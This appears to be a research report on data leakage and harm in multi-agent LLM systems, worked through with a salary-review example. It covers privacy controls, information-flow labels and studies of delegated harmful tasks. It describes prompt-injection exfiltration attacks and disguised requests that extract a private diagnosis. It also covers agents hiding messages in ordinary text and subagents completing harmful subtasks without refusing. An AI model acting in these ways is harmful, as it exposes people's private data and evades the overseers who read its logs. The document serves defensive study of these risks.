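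Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one for an attacker who knew how the database was organised and one for an attacker who didn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes, and ran every combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the right data reached the right address.

| Model | Questions per successful attack, attacker knows the database | Attacker doesn't know it |
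|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | One success in 1,500 runs | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | None |

All but one of the models were vulnerable to at least one attack, though o4-mini only barely. Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious, but it failed in a variation without an email agent, where the attack tried to copy the private data into the public table. These attacks succeeded about once in 78 questions with the smallest database and once in 500 with the largest.

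An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous, because the planted text stays in the database and could work each time a question retrieves it. Naik and colleagues estimate that at one success in 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose the data within five days, assuming each person asks about one such question per day.

A strong orchestrator did not make up for weak subagents. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the subagents, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction in its reports, so Claude never saw the original wording, which might have revealed the attack. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), false entries in a store similarly misled an orchestrator through a weaker subagent's reports, although the orchestrator almost never went wrong when it read the same entries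 itself.

The salary assistant divides access more finely than this system did. A hidden instruction in a performance review reaches the performance agent, which can't query payroll. To obtain a salary, the attack would need that agent to repeat the instruction in its report and the orchestrator to respond by sending the payroll agent a new brief. OMNI-LEAK shows that an orchestrator may do this, but each extra step is another chance for the attack to fail. The payroll agent is the weak point if staff can edit any text in their own payroll records, such as a preferred name.

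All five models date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The gap in the access control exists whichever model is used, and a model that resists more attacks makes the gap harder to exploit but doesn't close it.

### Combining harmless pieces

Suppose a team of three people earns $210,000 in total, and an agent that checks budgets may read that figure. If it also learns that two of them earn $65,000 and $70,000, it can work out the third salary:

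$$210{,}000 - 65{,}000 - 70{,}000 = 75{,}000$$

Someone can deduce a secret by combining several responses, even if no agent has repeated it and nobody has tricked an agent into fetching it. *Agents That Know Too Much* calls this "composition" and uses "inference" for cases where a single response is enough to deduce the secret.

The chain rule for mutual information describes what happened:

$$I(S;A,B) = I(S;A) + I(S;B \mid A)$$

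Here $S$ is the secret (the third salary), $A$ is the other two salaries, which the agent learns first, and $B$ is the total, which it learns next. $I(S;A,B)$ is how much $A$ and $B$ together reveal about $S$, $I(S;A)$ is how much $A$ reveals alone, and $I(S;B \mid A)$ is how much $B$ adds once the agent knows $A$. All three are measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

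If each salary is equally likely to be $65,000, $70,000 or $75,000, regardless of the other two, identifying the third salary takes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

| What the agent knows | What it reveals about the third salary |
|---|---|
| The other two salaries | 0 bits |
| The total | 0.33 bits on average |
| Both | 1.58 bits |

The other two salaries reveal nothing about the third, because they don't affect it. The total alone reveals little, and a total of $210,000 is compatible with all three possible values. But an agent that already has the two salaries can subtract them from the total to find the third, which gives it all 1.58 bits of information about that salary.

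A check of one entry at a time measures only the first two rows of the table, so it would probably approve both entries. The leak is in $I(S;B \mid A)$, which depends on what the reader already knows. The total is harmless to an agent that has seen no salaries, but it reveals the secret to one that has seen two. To catch this, the software would need a record of everything each agent has read, and even that would miss what a reader knows from elsewhere, such as a colleague's salary heard in conversation.

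Language models can't always recognise such combinations either. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, created 119 scenarios in which several agents each held one harmless table. In one example, the tables covered customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. An attacking agent could ask for each in turn and learn that a customer called John had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but had no diagnosed heart condition, which suggests that he was worried about his heart. The defending agents could refuse to answer any question.

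With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, defenders kept the secret in 31.1% of cases using Qwen3-32B, 34.1% using Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% using GPT-5.

The results for Qwen and Gemini are weaker than they look. Patil and colleagues also tested combinations that revealed nothing sensitive, which the defenders should have allowed. The questioner obtained these in 68.9% of cases with Qwen and 65.9% with Gemini, exactly as often as it obtained the secrets. Those two models apparently didn't distinguish secrets from harmless facts, and when they didn't reveal a secret, they may simply have failed to answer. GPT-5 did distinguish them, since it revealed harmless information in 63.6% of cases and secrets in 29.5%.

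Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan of which agents to ask and what to ask them, which a real attacker would have to work out. The defenders kept 86% to 90% of secrets when they pooled their records of the attacker's questions and any one of them could veto an answer. That fits the chain rule, since the defenders then knew what the attacker already had. But pooling the records also showed each agent more than its own task required.

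Someone outside the system may combine pieces of information that agents reveal separately. When a research agent has internal company documents in its context and searches the web, the search provider receives a series of queries. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tested six open models and found that agents often leaked company information through such queries, which can reveal more together than any one does alone. Training the agents only to do better research made the leaks worse.

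### Small leaks along a chain of agents

Pieces of different secrets can also collect in one text as it passes from agent to agent. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed a chain of $N$ agents. Agent $i$ has private information $S_i$, reads the previous agent's output $O_{i-1}$ and writes its own output $O_i$. Suppose each output reveals at most $\epsilon_i$ about its own agent's private information, so that $I(O_i;S_i) \leq \epsilon_i$. If the agents' private information is independent, then the final output satisfies

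$$I(O_N; S_1, \dots, S_N) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{N} 2^{N-i}\epsilon_i$$

In this formula, the weight given to an agent's leak doubles with every agent that follows it. Five agents that each leak at most 0.1 bits could together leak up to 3.1 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that early leaks dominate and leakage can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

But the formula is only an upper limit, and a tighter one follows from the same assumptions. The chain rule separates the last agent's private information from the rest:

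$$I(O_N; S_1, \dots, S_N) = I(O_N;S_N) + I(O_N; S_1, \dots, S_{N-1} \mid S_N)$$

The first term is at most $\epsilon_N$. The second is at most $I(O_{N-1}; S_1, \dots, S_{N-1})$, because the last agent learns about the earlier secrets only through $O_{N-1}$ and can't pass on more about them than $O_{N-1}$ contains. Repeating the argument for each earlier agent bounds the total leak by the sum of the $\epsilon_i$, which is 0.5 bits for the five agents.

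For example, suppose three agents each hold one of the team's salaries. The first passes on its salary, the second adds its own and passes on the sum, and the third adds the last salary to produce the total. With the three equally likely values, the agents' outputs reveal about 1.58, 0.61 and 0.33 bits about their own salaries. These add up to about 2.5 bits, exactly what the total reveals about the three salaries jointly. The doubling formula allows 7.9 bits, more than the 4.8 bits the three salaries contain.

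Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also tested chains of two to five small models. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on medical exam questions, they estimated that the average agent's output revealed 0.49 units of its own private information in a chain of two and 1.05 in a chain of five. An adversary's success rate at guessing that information rose from 58% to 79%.

This is a different effect from the amplification their theorem predicts, although they present it as the same one. The theorem takes each agent's leak as given and bounds how much the final output can reveal. In the experiment, the average agent leaked more in longer chains, even though the fourth agent's job was to remove private information and the fifth's was to check the result. The private information in the medical test was material such as hidden prompts and internal settings, so the figures may not apply to patients' records.

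An output can depend on a secret without mentioning it, and agents could deliberately use this to pass information. Research has shown that models can hide messages in text that looks ordinary to a human reader, so reading the log can't rule out hidden messages between agents.

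## Enforcing need-to-know with labels and access rules

An instruction such as "never reveal anyone's rating" leaves the ratings in the agent's context, where they can influence anything the model writes. The instruction works only if the model detects every output that would reveal a rating.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an outsider can prevent that recognition. In one scenario, an assistant knows the mental health diagnosis of a man called Mark, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. When someone requests information, the assistant's instructions require it to check who is asking, ask Mark for consent and wait for his direct reply. Across 105 such scenarios, earlier attacks, which used tricks such as impersonating Mark, obtained at most 3.0% of the private items, while three new attacks obtained far more.

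| What Emily does | How the information gets out | Items leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a document with a blank section for the assistant's notes | The assistant fills in the section | 52.2% |
| Shares a mixture of true and false records and asks for a clean-up | The assistant deletes the false records, so the rest must be true | 75.6% |
| Asks by email for the one-word reply "completed", and puts the real request in a shared document | The assistant writes the details in the document | 43.8% |

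The model didn't treat any of these as a request for information, so it often didn't start the procedure. In the clean-up, the assistant wrote nothing secret, so a filter on its output would have found nothing. An assistant without access to the diagnosis couldn't have leaked it in any of these ways.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that each program gets only the permissions its job requires. For example, a payroll agent can query the payroll database and an email agent can send email, but neither can do both.

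In a hierarchy, the rule also has to cover permissions that one agent passes to another. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating system for agents that enforces

$$S_{\text{child}} \subseteq S_{\text{parent}}$$

where $S$ is the largest set of permissions an agent may ever have. The software checks this against a cryptographic signature before it issues a subagent's credentials, so a careless setting further down the delegation tree can't widen them. If several policies apply to an agent, it gets only the permissions that all of them allow.

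This is a problem for the salary review, because the payroll agent reads bank details that the orchestrator shouldn't see, and the orchestrator can't pass on a permission outside its own limit. One solution is to include payroll records in the orchestrator's limit and add a policy that stops it from opening them itself.

Least privilege doesn't control where information goes after an agent has read it, which is the gap that the OMNI-LEAK attacks exploited.

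### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, separated the right to read information from the right to pass it on. Every piece of data has a security class, which can stand for a level of secrecy, a category or a need to know. Writing $A \to B$ means that information of class $A$ may flow to a place of class $B$, and $A \oplus B$ is the class of anything made from both. If a program combines inputs of classes $A_1$ to $A_n$ and puts the result in a place of class $B$, the flow is secure only if

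$$A_1 \oplus A_2 \oplus \dots \oplus A_n \to B$$

The combined class must be the least strict class that is at least as strict as every input's class. One requirement for an ordering to be a lattice, in the mathematical sense, is that any two classes can be combined this way.

The simplest example is a ladder that runs from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the American research organisation MITRE formulated two rules for such systems. A program may not read anything above its clearance, and it may not write to anything below it. In Denning's notation, a program of class $P$ may read $A$ only if $A \to P$ and write to $B$ only if $P \to B$. Information can therefore pass from $A$ to $B$ through the program only if $A \to P \to B$. The ban on writing downwards would stop the payroll agent from putting bank details in a report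 for a reader with lower clearance.

Ranked access levels suit the salary review poorly because neither agent ranks above the other. The payroll agent may see bank details but not ratings, and the reverse is true of the performance agent. Denning also describes classes made of categories, such as medical, financial and criminal. Information derived from medical and financial records may then go only to places cleared for both.

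*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) assigns numbered levels to agents and information. An agent may receive only information at its own level or below, and may send messages only to agents at its own level or below. The limit on sending stops a low-level agent from feeding false information to a high-level one, but it allows the downward messages that Bell and LaPadula's second rule forbids. Secrecy then depends on the software assigning the right level to each message.

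In one test, an attacker spent 50 turns trying to get invented personal information from six agents. AgentSafe blocked 80.7% of attempts at turn 5 but only 55.2% at turn 50. Without it, the agents blocked 34.2% at turn 5 and 27.9% at turn 50.

### The salary review with labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies Denning's rules to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. One kind of label in FIDES lists the people who may read a piece of data. If a text draws on two pieces, only people on both lists may read it.

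For an ordinary program, a compiler can check which results depend on which inputs. Denning and Denning used this in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* to prove that a program's public results don't depend on its secret inputs. A language model has no comparable code to check, so FIDES assumes that everything in the context may have affected the output. It gives the context a label that combines the restrictions on everything the model has read, and applies that label to everything the model writes.

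Before a message leaves, ordinary software checks that

$$R \subseteq S$$

where $R$ is everyone who would receive the message and $S$ is everyone its label allows.

Suppose two of the twelve people in the salary review are Ana and Ben.

| The orchestrator reads | Who may read that item | Who may read anything the orchestrator writes next |
|---|---|---|
| The published pay rules | All staff | All staff |
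| Ana's salary | Ana, the department head, personnel staff | Ana, the department head, personnel staff |
| Ben's salary | Ben, the department head, personnel staff | The department head, personnel staff |
| Ana's rating | The department head, personnel staff | The department head, personnel staff |

The orchestrator can send its proposals to the department head, but once it has read Ben's salary, it can't write to Ana, even about her own pay. An email agent that receives a brief from this orchestrator inherits its label, so it can't write to her either.

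The restriction is meant to keep the orchestrator from copying Ben's salary into Ana's letter by mistake, but it leaves the salary assistant unable to send any letters.

Costa and colleagues measured how such restrictions affect an agent's performance on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The labels in this test mainly recorded whether data was trustworthy, and an agent that had read untrusted text could no longer take certain actions. The number of successful prompt injections against an agent based on GPT-4o fell from 152 without checks to zero with them. The agent's average success rate over the four groups of tasks also fell, from 84% to 42%, even when nobody was attacking it.

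### Keeping the orchestrator's context clean

FIDES reduces this loss by hiding restricted data from the model that plans the work. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, the software stores it and gives the model only a name, such as "salary_7". The model can choose where to put salary_7, and the software inserts the figure there. Ana's approved salary can then go into her letter while the orchestrator's context keeps its original label.

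Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden data. To apply the rule about recent pay changes, the orchestrator must determine whom it affects. FIDES lets it send the question to a second model, which reads the data, has no tools and must answer in a fixed format such as yes or no. The programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models this way in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the division as a way to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

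A subagent can do the second model's job. The payroll agent would read the full records, and software would reject any report that wasn't a list of twelve yes-or-no answers. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so the company could allow it into a context where the record itself is prohibited.

That limit has to apply to all the questions together. Otherwise, an orchestrator could ask whether a salary is above one amount, then another, halving the range each time. Seventeen answers are enough to identify one whole-dollar salary from $2^{17}$, or 131,072, possibilities.

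Narrow answers also bring back the problem of missing information. If the payroll agent can reply only yes or no, it can't mention that a recent change merely corrected a typing error.

With its checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of the AgentDojo tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 42%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, its advantage grew to 16 percentage points. Some failures were by design, such as refusing to make a payment after reading instructions in an untrusted file. In others, GPT-4o confused the names of the hidden data, a mistake that current models probably make less often. These tests hid data only when it was untrusted, so they don't show how much hiding secrets would reduce performance.

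### When a model has read several entries together

Labelling an agent's context as a whole can make its memory almost useless. Zou and colleagues give the example of a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an extract from a public web page. Because the email is secret and the web page is untrusted, everything the agent remembers from the session is labelled secret and untrusted, including the preference.

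AgentKernel labels each memory entry separately instead. It divides the session into segments with known sources, proposes entries to remember, and works out which segments support each one. It then looks for the least strict label that still covers that support, so the preference would stay trusted and public.

This is more practical, but the labels are less certain. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could blur the boundaries between segments so that an entry gets a label that is too permissive. They rely on other controls, such as limits on the files and network addresses each tool can reach, to contain the damage.

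The sources that support an entry can also differ from the sources that influenced it. Suppose the orchestrator has read all twelve ratings and writes a list of the department's staff. The staff directory supports every name on the list, so the entry looks public. But if the orchestrator ordered the names by rating, the list reveals the ranking. Twelve names have $12!$ possible orders, so the order can carry up to 28.8 bits.

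A label on an entry is therefore reliable only if the software also controls what the model has read when it writes the entry. Costa and colleagues describe a method from Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone. If the orchestrator regenerated the staff list from the directory alone, the ratings could no longer affect the order.

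Another approach is to filter the information before the model reads any of it. In *Authorization Before Context* (2026), Sibo Liu attaches to each remembered fact $m$ the group of people who were present when the agent recorded it, $\text{Aud}(m)$. If the people in the current conversation are $V$, the fact may enter the context only if

$$V \subseteq \text{Aud}(m)$$

The software can reuse a fact from a group conversation in a private one with a member of that group, but not the reverse. If it can't identify who is present, it supplies only public facts.

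This rule also gives safe labels to new entries. Everyone in $V$ was entitled to every fact in the context, so a new entry that the software marks as readable by $V$ can't expose any of those facts to someone who wasn't entitled to them.

In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. Sibo Liu points out that this result follows from the rule, so the test mainly shows that the code applies the rule correctly. That is still worth checking, because a missing check in the code exposed MemClaw's entries.

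The method blocks some harmless uses. If Ana and Ben each told the assistant the same fact in private, it can't mention the fact when they are together. The store also contained summaries that might combine facts from several groups. The software couldn't check these fact by fact, so it withheld them from everyone except the assistant's owner.

By the same rule, only the department head may read anything the orchestrator writes while working for the department head alone, so somebody has to decide to release Ana's new salary before it can be sent to her.

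### Who decides what a summary reveals

Declassification means deliberately releasing information to readers its label would exclude. Every useful system needs some. In the salary assistant, Ana's new salary depends on her rating and the department's budget, which she isn't allowed to see, so the labels alone would never let her learn the salary. The department head's approval declassifies it.

Even a careful person can misjudge what a release reveals. If the published rules give a 4% raise for the top rating and 2% for the next, Ana can work out her rating from her letter. The department head approved the salary but may not have meant to disclose the rating.

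Costa and colleagues suggest releasing information only from a context that contains no untrusted text, so that a prompt injection can't trigger a release. The decision to release information can still be wrong for other reasons.

FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues' defence against the attacks on Mark's assistant, has three levels. Private records are at the top, the agent's context is in the middle once it has read one, and outside destinations are at the bottom. Ordinary software intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It always allows messages to people the owner trusts and always blocks messages to people on a blacklist. For everyone else, a separate model receives the relevant private records and the proposed text, but not the conversation in which Emily disguised her request. It returns only "safe" or "blocked".

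With FlowSeal, the three attacks obtained 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% of the private items, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless requests. With the simplest set of privacy instructions, it completed 75.9%, but the shared-document attack obtained 31.8% of the items.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a private record reaches an unauthorised destination unless the checker wrongly approves it, but that exception covers most of the difficult cases. When they replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every message to an unfamiliar person, the agent completed none of the harmless requests. When they approved every such message instead, the shared-document attack obtained 24.9% of the items. The labels determine when the checker runs, but a language model still judges what the text reveals. The checker failed most often when the agent rephrased a private fact or put it inside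 a longer sentence.

FlowSeal also failed to deliver much of the information that owners were willing to release. When owners agreed to every request for consent, it delivered 32.7% of the records that people had legitimately asked for, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences. It asked for consent less often than they did.

**Minimum-Necessary Communication.** *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) leaves much of the judgement to the application's developers. In its example, an agent knows why someone is unavailable and has to help a coordinator find a meeting time. The developers list in advance what the agent could send, such as the full explanation, a redacted summary or a single free slot. Software removes the options that break the rules or wouldn't let the coordinator do its job, then picks the remaining option with the lowest estimated risk.

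The message carries a contract that the software continues to enforce:

$$c = (p, r, F, \ell, \phi, \mu)$$

Here $p$ is the purpose, $r$ the recipient, $F$ the permitted fields, $\ell$ how long the message remains valid, $\phi$ where it may go next, and $\mu$ whether an agent may store it. Anything derived from the message must have a contract at least as strict. In the salary review, the orchestrator could receive the date of Ana's last pay change for one check of the rules, without permission to forward or store it.

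Xu and colleagues ran each method 600 times with three small models. They measured how much access to the agents' internal messages, in addition to the final result, improved an attacker's guesses of a private fact. Without protection, the best of five attackers gained 32.6 percentage points. With MNC it gained 3.5, and the agents completed 56.7% of their tasks instead of 37.3%. Rewriting messages as short answers without a contract reduced the attacker's gain to 6.3 points, but the agents completed only 32.5% of their tasks, so brevity doesn't explain the improvement.

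The contract had its largest effect after messages were delivered. In a test where every method sent the same text, other agents succeeded in 99.9% of attempts to forward, log, store or retrieve it against the rules when the system only rewrote messages, compared with 0.4% under MNC. A monitor that enforced the rules without choosing shorter content held the rate to 0.8%, but the attacker still gained 24.6 points against it in the main test.

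Some tasks have no short, safe answer because the recipient needs evidence drawn from the private data. In 400 tests that included such tasks, unprotected agents succeeded 86.5% of the time but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. MNC reduced success to 68.4% and exposure to 4.2%. A version that could hand the private part of a task to a trusted "broker" succeeded in 80.4% of cases and exposed information in 1.6%. Like FIDES's second model, the broker reads the secret and returns only an authorised result.

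That version also keeps a running total of the estimated risk from everything already sent, which could help catch someone who already knows two salaries and asks for the team's total. A tight limit on the running total reduces task success, though. Of the limits Xu and colleagues tried, the strictest held the attacker's gain to 1.2 points but lowered task success to 42.1%, while one ten times looser allowed a gain of 4.8 points with 56.7% task success. The running total is also only as good as the risk estimates, and if the developers leave a safe option off their list, MNC can't find it.

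### The schemes compared

The leak figures below measure different things in different tests, so they can't rank the systems.

| System | What the rule controls | Leakage, without → with | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSafe | Which level of agent may receive a message | Successful attempts to obtain information at turn 50: 72.2% → 44.8% | Not in the main results |
| AgentKernel | The label on each memory entry | Not measured | Not measured |
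| Authorisation before context | Which facts enter the context | Forbidden facts entered in 0 of 79 scenarios with the rule | Not measured |
| FlowSeal | Each message to the outside | Items lost to the shared-document attack: 31.8% → 0.5% | Harmless requests: 75.9% → 72.4% |
| MNC | The content of a message and its later use | Attacker's gain: 32.6 → 3.5 points | 37.3% → 56.7% |

For FlowSeal, "without" means the simplest privacy instructions.

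For the salary assistant, filtering data before it enters an agent's context seems the best default, because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment. It can keep ratings from the payroll agent and Ben's salary from the agent that writes to Ana. The orchestrator still has to combine pay and ratings, so it also needs a controlled way to release results. A fixed set of fields, in the style of MNC, would work better here than a model that checks free text, because the company already knows what a salary letter should contain.

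### What the rules leave open

Labels stop agents from copying secrets directly to the wrong readers only if the labels are correct and every route passes through the checks. An agent that has its own password for the payroll database, or direct access to the database's files, can bypass AgentKernel. Sibo Liu's rule depends on the messaging system to identify everyone in a conversation. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection and compromised tools from the threats FlowSeal covers.

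Information can also escape without anyone copying it. Denning gives the example of a program that sets $b$ to 0 only if $a$ is 0. If $b$ started with another value, anyone who reads $b$ afterwards knows whether $a$ was 0, even if the program never changed $b$. Denning calls this an implicit flow.

The salary assistant would have a hidden information flow if the orchestrator started email agents only for people getting a rise. Anyone who could read the delegation tree would learn who was getting nothing, even though the tree contains no salaries. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues note that a rule strict enough to do so would forbid almost any publicly visible action after an agent had read a secret. The company could avoid the leak in this case by starting twelve email agents every year and sending everyone a letter, whether or not their pay changed.

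An agent's choice of words can also reveal information. Suppose the payroll agent may report only that someone isn't due a rise, but it writes "not eligible" for people with a recent pay change and "no increase" for people with a low rating. The rule allows both messages, but a reader who knows the pattern can infer the reason from the wording. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) calls this selection-channel leakage and proposes software that chooses the form of an authorised message by a fixed procedure or by public random numbers. Fixed wording would also leave an agent much less room to hide a message in ordinary-looking text.

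Refusing access can itself reveal information. Denning warned that a program could attempt forbidden operations in a pattern that spells out a secret, which the program's owner could then read in the error log. Leaving the attempts out of the log closes that route but makes faults harder to find. In Sibo Liu's system, a direct search for a person or thing gets the same "not found" reply whether the entry is missing or the reader isn't allowed to see it.

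In 1973, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, the general problem of how to stop a program that works on someone's confidential data from leaking it. According to Denning, the usual solution was to make the program forget everything when the job ended. An email agent meets that condition if the software deletes its context after each email.

But a program can also leak information while it runs, through what Lampson called covert channels, such as its effect on how busy the computer is. Denning's model excludes these, and FIDES and AgentKernel exclude timing. If the payroll agent makes an extra query whenever someone's salary has changed recently, someone reading a log of lookup times could tell whose pay had changed. Returning every report a fixed time after its request would hide the difference, but every lookup would then take as long as the slowest one.

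## When no agent sees enough to notice harm

Access rules that keep a secret from an agent can also keep the agent from noticing that a job is harmful. Suppose three people in the salary review missed their targets because they were ill. The performance agent reads about the missed targets, but not the reason, and gives all three low ratings. The payroll agent sees their sick pay but no ratings. The orchestrator combines salaries and ratings and proposes the smallest rises for those three. Nobody asked for this, it may be unlawful, and no agent saw both the sick pay and the ratings, which together would have revealed the problem. Anthropic has similarly warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted outcomes.

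A job can also be harmful from the start. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can refuse one only if it recognises the harm. It does so from the purpose of the task, the people affected and the surrounding steps, and a need-to-know brief may leave out all three. For example, an email agent that receives only a name, a figure and a template can't tell whether the letter it writes is fair.

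On the other hand, dividing a job gives more agents a chance to refuse it. If each of $k$ agents refuses independently with probability $q$, and any refusal stops the job, the system refuses with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Five agents that each refuse 25% of harmful jobs would together stop 76% of them. Dividing a job among agents is therefore dangerous only if their narrow views greatly reduce $q$, or if a refusal doesn't stop the job.

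### The same requests in thirteen arrangements

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to systems that differed only in how they organised their agents. There were 100 web browser tasks (such as fraud), 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 desktop computer tasks (such as harassment). The user was malicious, and the agents' instructions contained no safety rules, so any refusal came from the model's training.

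Nine of the 13 arrangements were a single agent, six kinds of star, a chain and a mesh. The other four were stars or meshes whose agents had access to more memory. Hagag and colleagues sorted the runs into four outcomes: refusal during planning, refusal after delegation, some harmful actions without reaching the goal, and completed harm. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harm when agents kept their memory private. A "specialist" is an agent with only some of the tools, such as one that just fills in forms.

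| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, given a general plan | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| The same, given a detailed plan | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| The same, given one step at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
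| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On browser tasks, an orchestrator with four specialists did about three times as much harm as a single agent. It also completed more of the harmless tasks (97.6% compared with 92.9%), so a company that tested only the quality of the work would have preferred it. No arrangement was safest on every type of task. With four specialists, the star topology was the most dangerous of the three on browser tasks but the least dangerous on code and desktop tasks.

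GPT-4o refused 76 of the 100 browser tasks when it worked alone. With four specialists, the orchestrator refused 45, and the specialists caught only 2 of the 55 that reached them. Specialists did better on the other tasks, refusing 51 of the 119 code requests that got past the orchestrator and 9 of the 16 desktop tasks. A piece of code, or the screenshot that desktop specialists could take before acting, may reveal more about a task's purpose than a single form field does.

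Narrow briefs explain why the browser specialists refused so little, but not why the orchestrator, which had read the whole request, refused less than a single agent. Hagag and colleagues describe a gap in responsibility, in which orchestrators divide tasks without judging their safety and no agent assesses the whole job. Delegation doesn't always create this gap. With a single executor, the orchestrator refused 82% to 94% of browser tasks, more than the single agent did.

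Hagag and colleagues suggest that the mesh did well in the browser because its agents could see the goal and refuse individually. But a mesh also has no orchestrator, so the comparison changes two things at once. The mesh also completed only 81% of the harmless tasks. In a later summary on the website LessWrong, they write that they lack a coherent theory of why the effects differ so much between settings.

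Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 10 and 31 browser tasks out of 100, or the chain's rise on code from 15 to 68 out of 160. But the mesh's apparent advantage over a single browser agent is only three tasks. On the desktop, each task is worth 2.3 percentage points, so the chain's increase from 4.5% to 15.9% is a rise from two tasks to seven. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, so it may have caused little harm there because it couldn't do the work.

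Language models scored the runs. Hagag and colleagues corrected the errors they found, then checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with the scores in 7% of those they checked. If the unchecked logs contain errors at a similar rate, differences of a few points mean little.

### Newer models

All six models attempted the browser tasks.

| Model | Completed harm, one agent | Highest rate in any arrangement |
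|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 41% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 45% |

GPT-5.4 also refused nearly all the code requests, and its rate of completed harm on them never exceeded 1.2%. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and the trend suggests that current leading models would refuse most openly harmful requests however a developer divided the work. GPT-4o's threefold increase is therefore evidence of how the failure can happen, but probably a poor estimate of its size today.

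However, partial harm also matters. When GPT-5.4 gave a detailed plan to one executor, it took some harmful actions in another 25 of the 100 browser tasks without reaching the goal, compared with 3 when it worked alone. In the desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks alone and 15.9% with a single executor. That difference is only two tasks, but both rates are well above 3%.

A model may also refuse an openly harmful request and still miss a danger that appears later. *Architecture Matters* tested only malicious users. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user's instruction was harmless, but the agent encountered something malicious while following it, such as a phishing email with a script attached. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the email and refused to download or run the script. As a subagent in CoAct-1, it almost never refused. *The Blind Spot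 of Agent Safety* attributes this to the subtasks hiding the user's intention, which would have alerted the model. It also found that models seem to check for harm mostly when they first read a task and rarely reconsider.

The problem may return when subagents run on cheaper, weaker models. Hagag and colleagues tested only systems that used the same model for every agent, but many products give subtasks to a weaker one. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, false records misled weaker subagents far more often than subagents as capable as the orchestrator. Believing a false record is a different mistake from overlooking a harmful purpose, but the result is still a reason for a company to test the mix of models it will run.

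### Does sharing memory help?

If agents miss harm because they see too little, sharing their memory might help. Hagag and colleagues compared private memory with two alternatives. One let each agent reread its own earlier reasoning, and the other let every agent read all the others' actions and reasoning. These are GPT-4o's rates of completed harm.

| Tasks and topology | Private | Own reasoning | Fully shared |
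|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31.0% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Browser, mesh | 7.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Code, star | 17.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Code, mesh | 20.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

Only the mesh on code tasks improved consistently. The paper counts two of the other cases as worse and three as showing no effect, while the LessWrong summary counts four as modestly worse and one as unchanged. Both use the same data, but their counts differ because some of the changes amount to one or two tasks. The mesh's improvement on code tasks is also small, from 33 completed tasks out of 160 to 24. If the runs are independent and sharing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The results therefore don't show that sharing memory makes these systems safer or more dangerous.

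They also don't test the most obvious remedy, telling subagents what the job is for. In an appendix, Hagag and colleagues say that each specialist in a star starts with a fresh context containing only the orchestrator's instruction, and that no shared memory carries the original request to a specialist "in any default configuration". They define full sharing as access to all agents' actions and reasoning, but don't specify whether that includes the request. With full sharing, specialists may have seen the purpose in the orchestrator's reasoning, but perhaps only in the middle of a long log. A direct test would add one sentence about the user's purpose to each brief and change nothing else.

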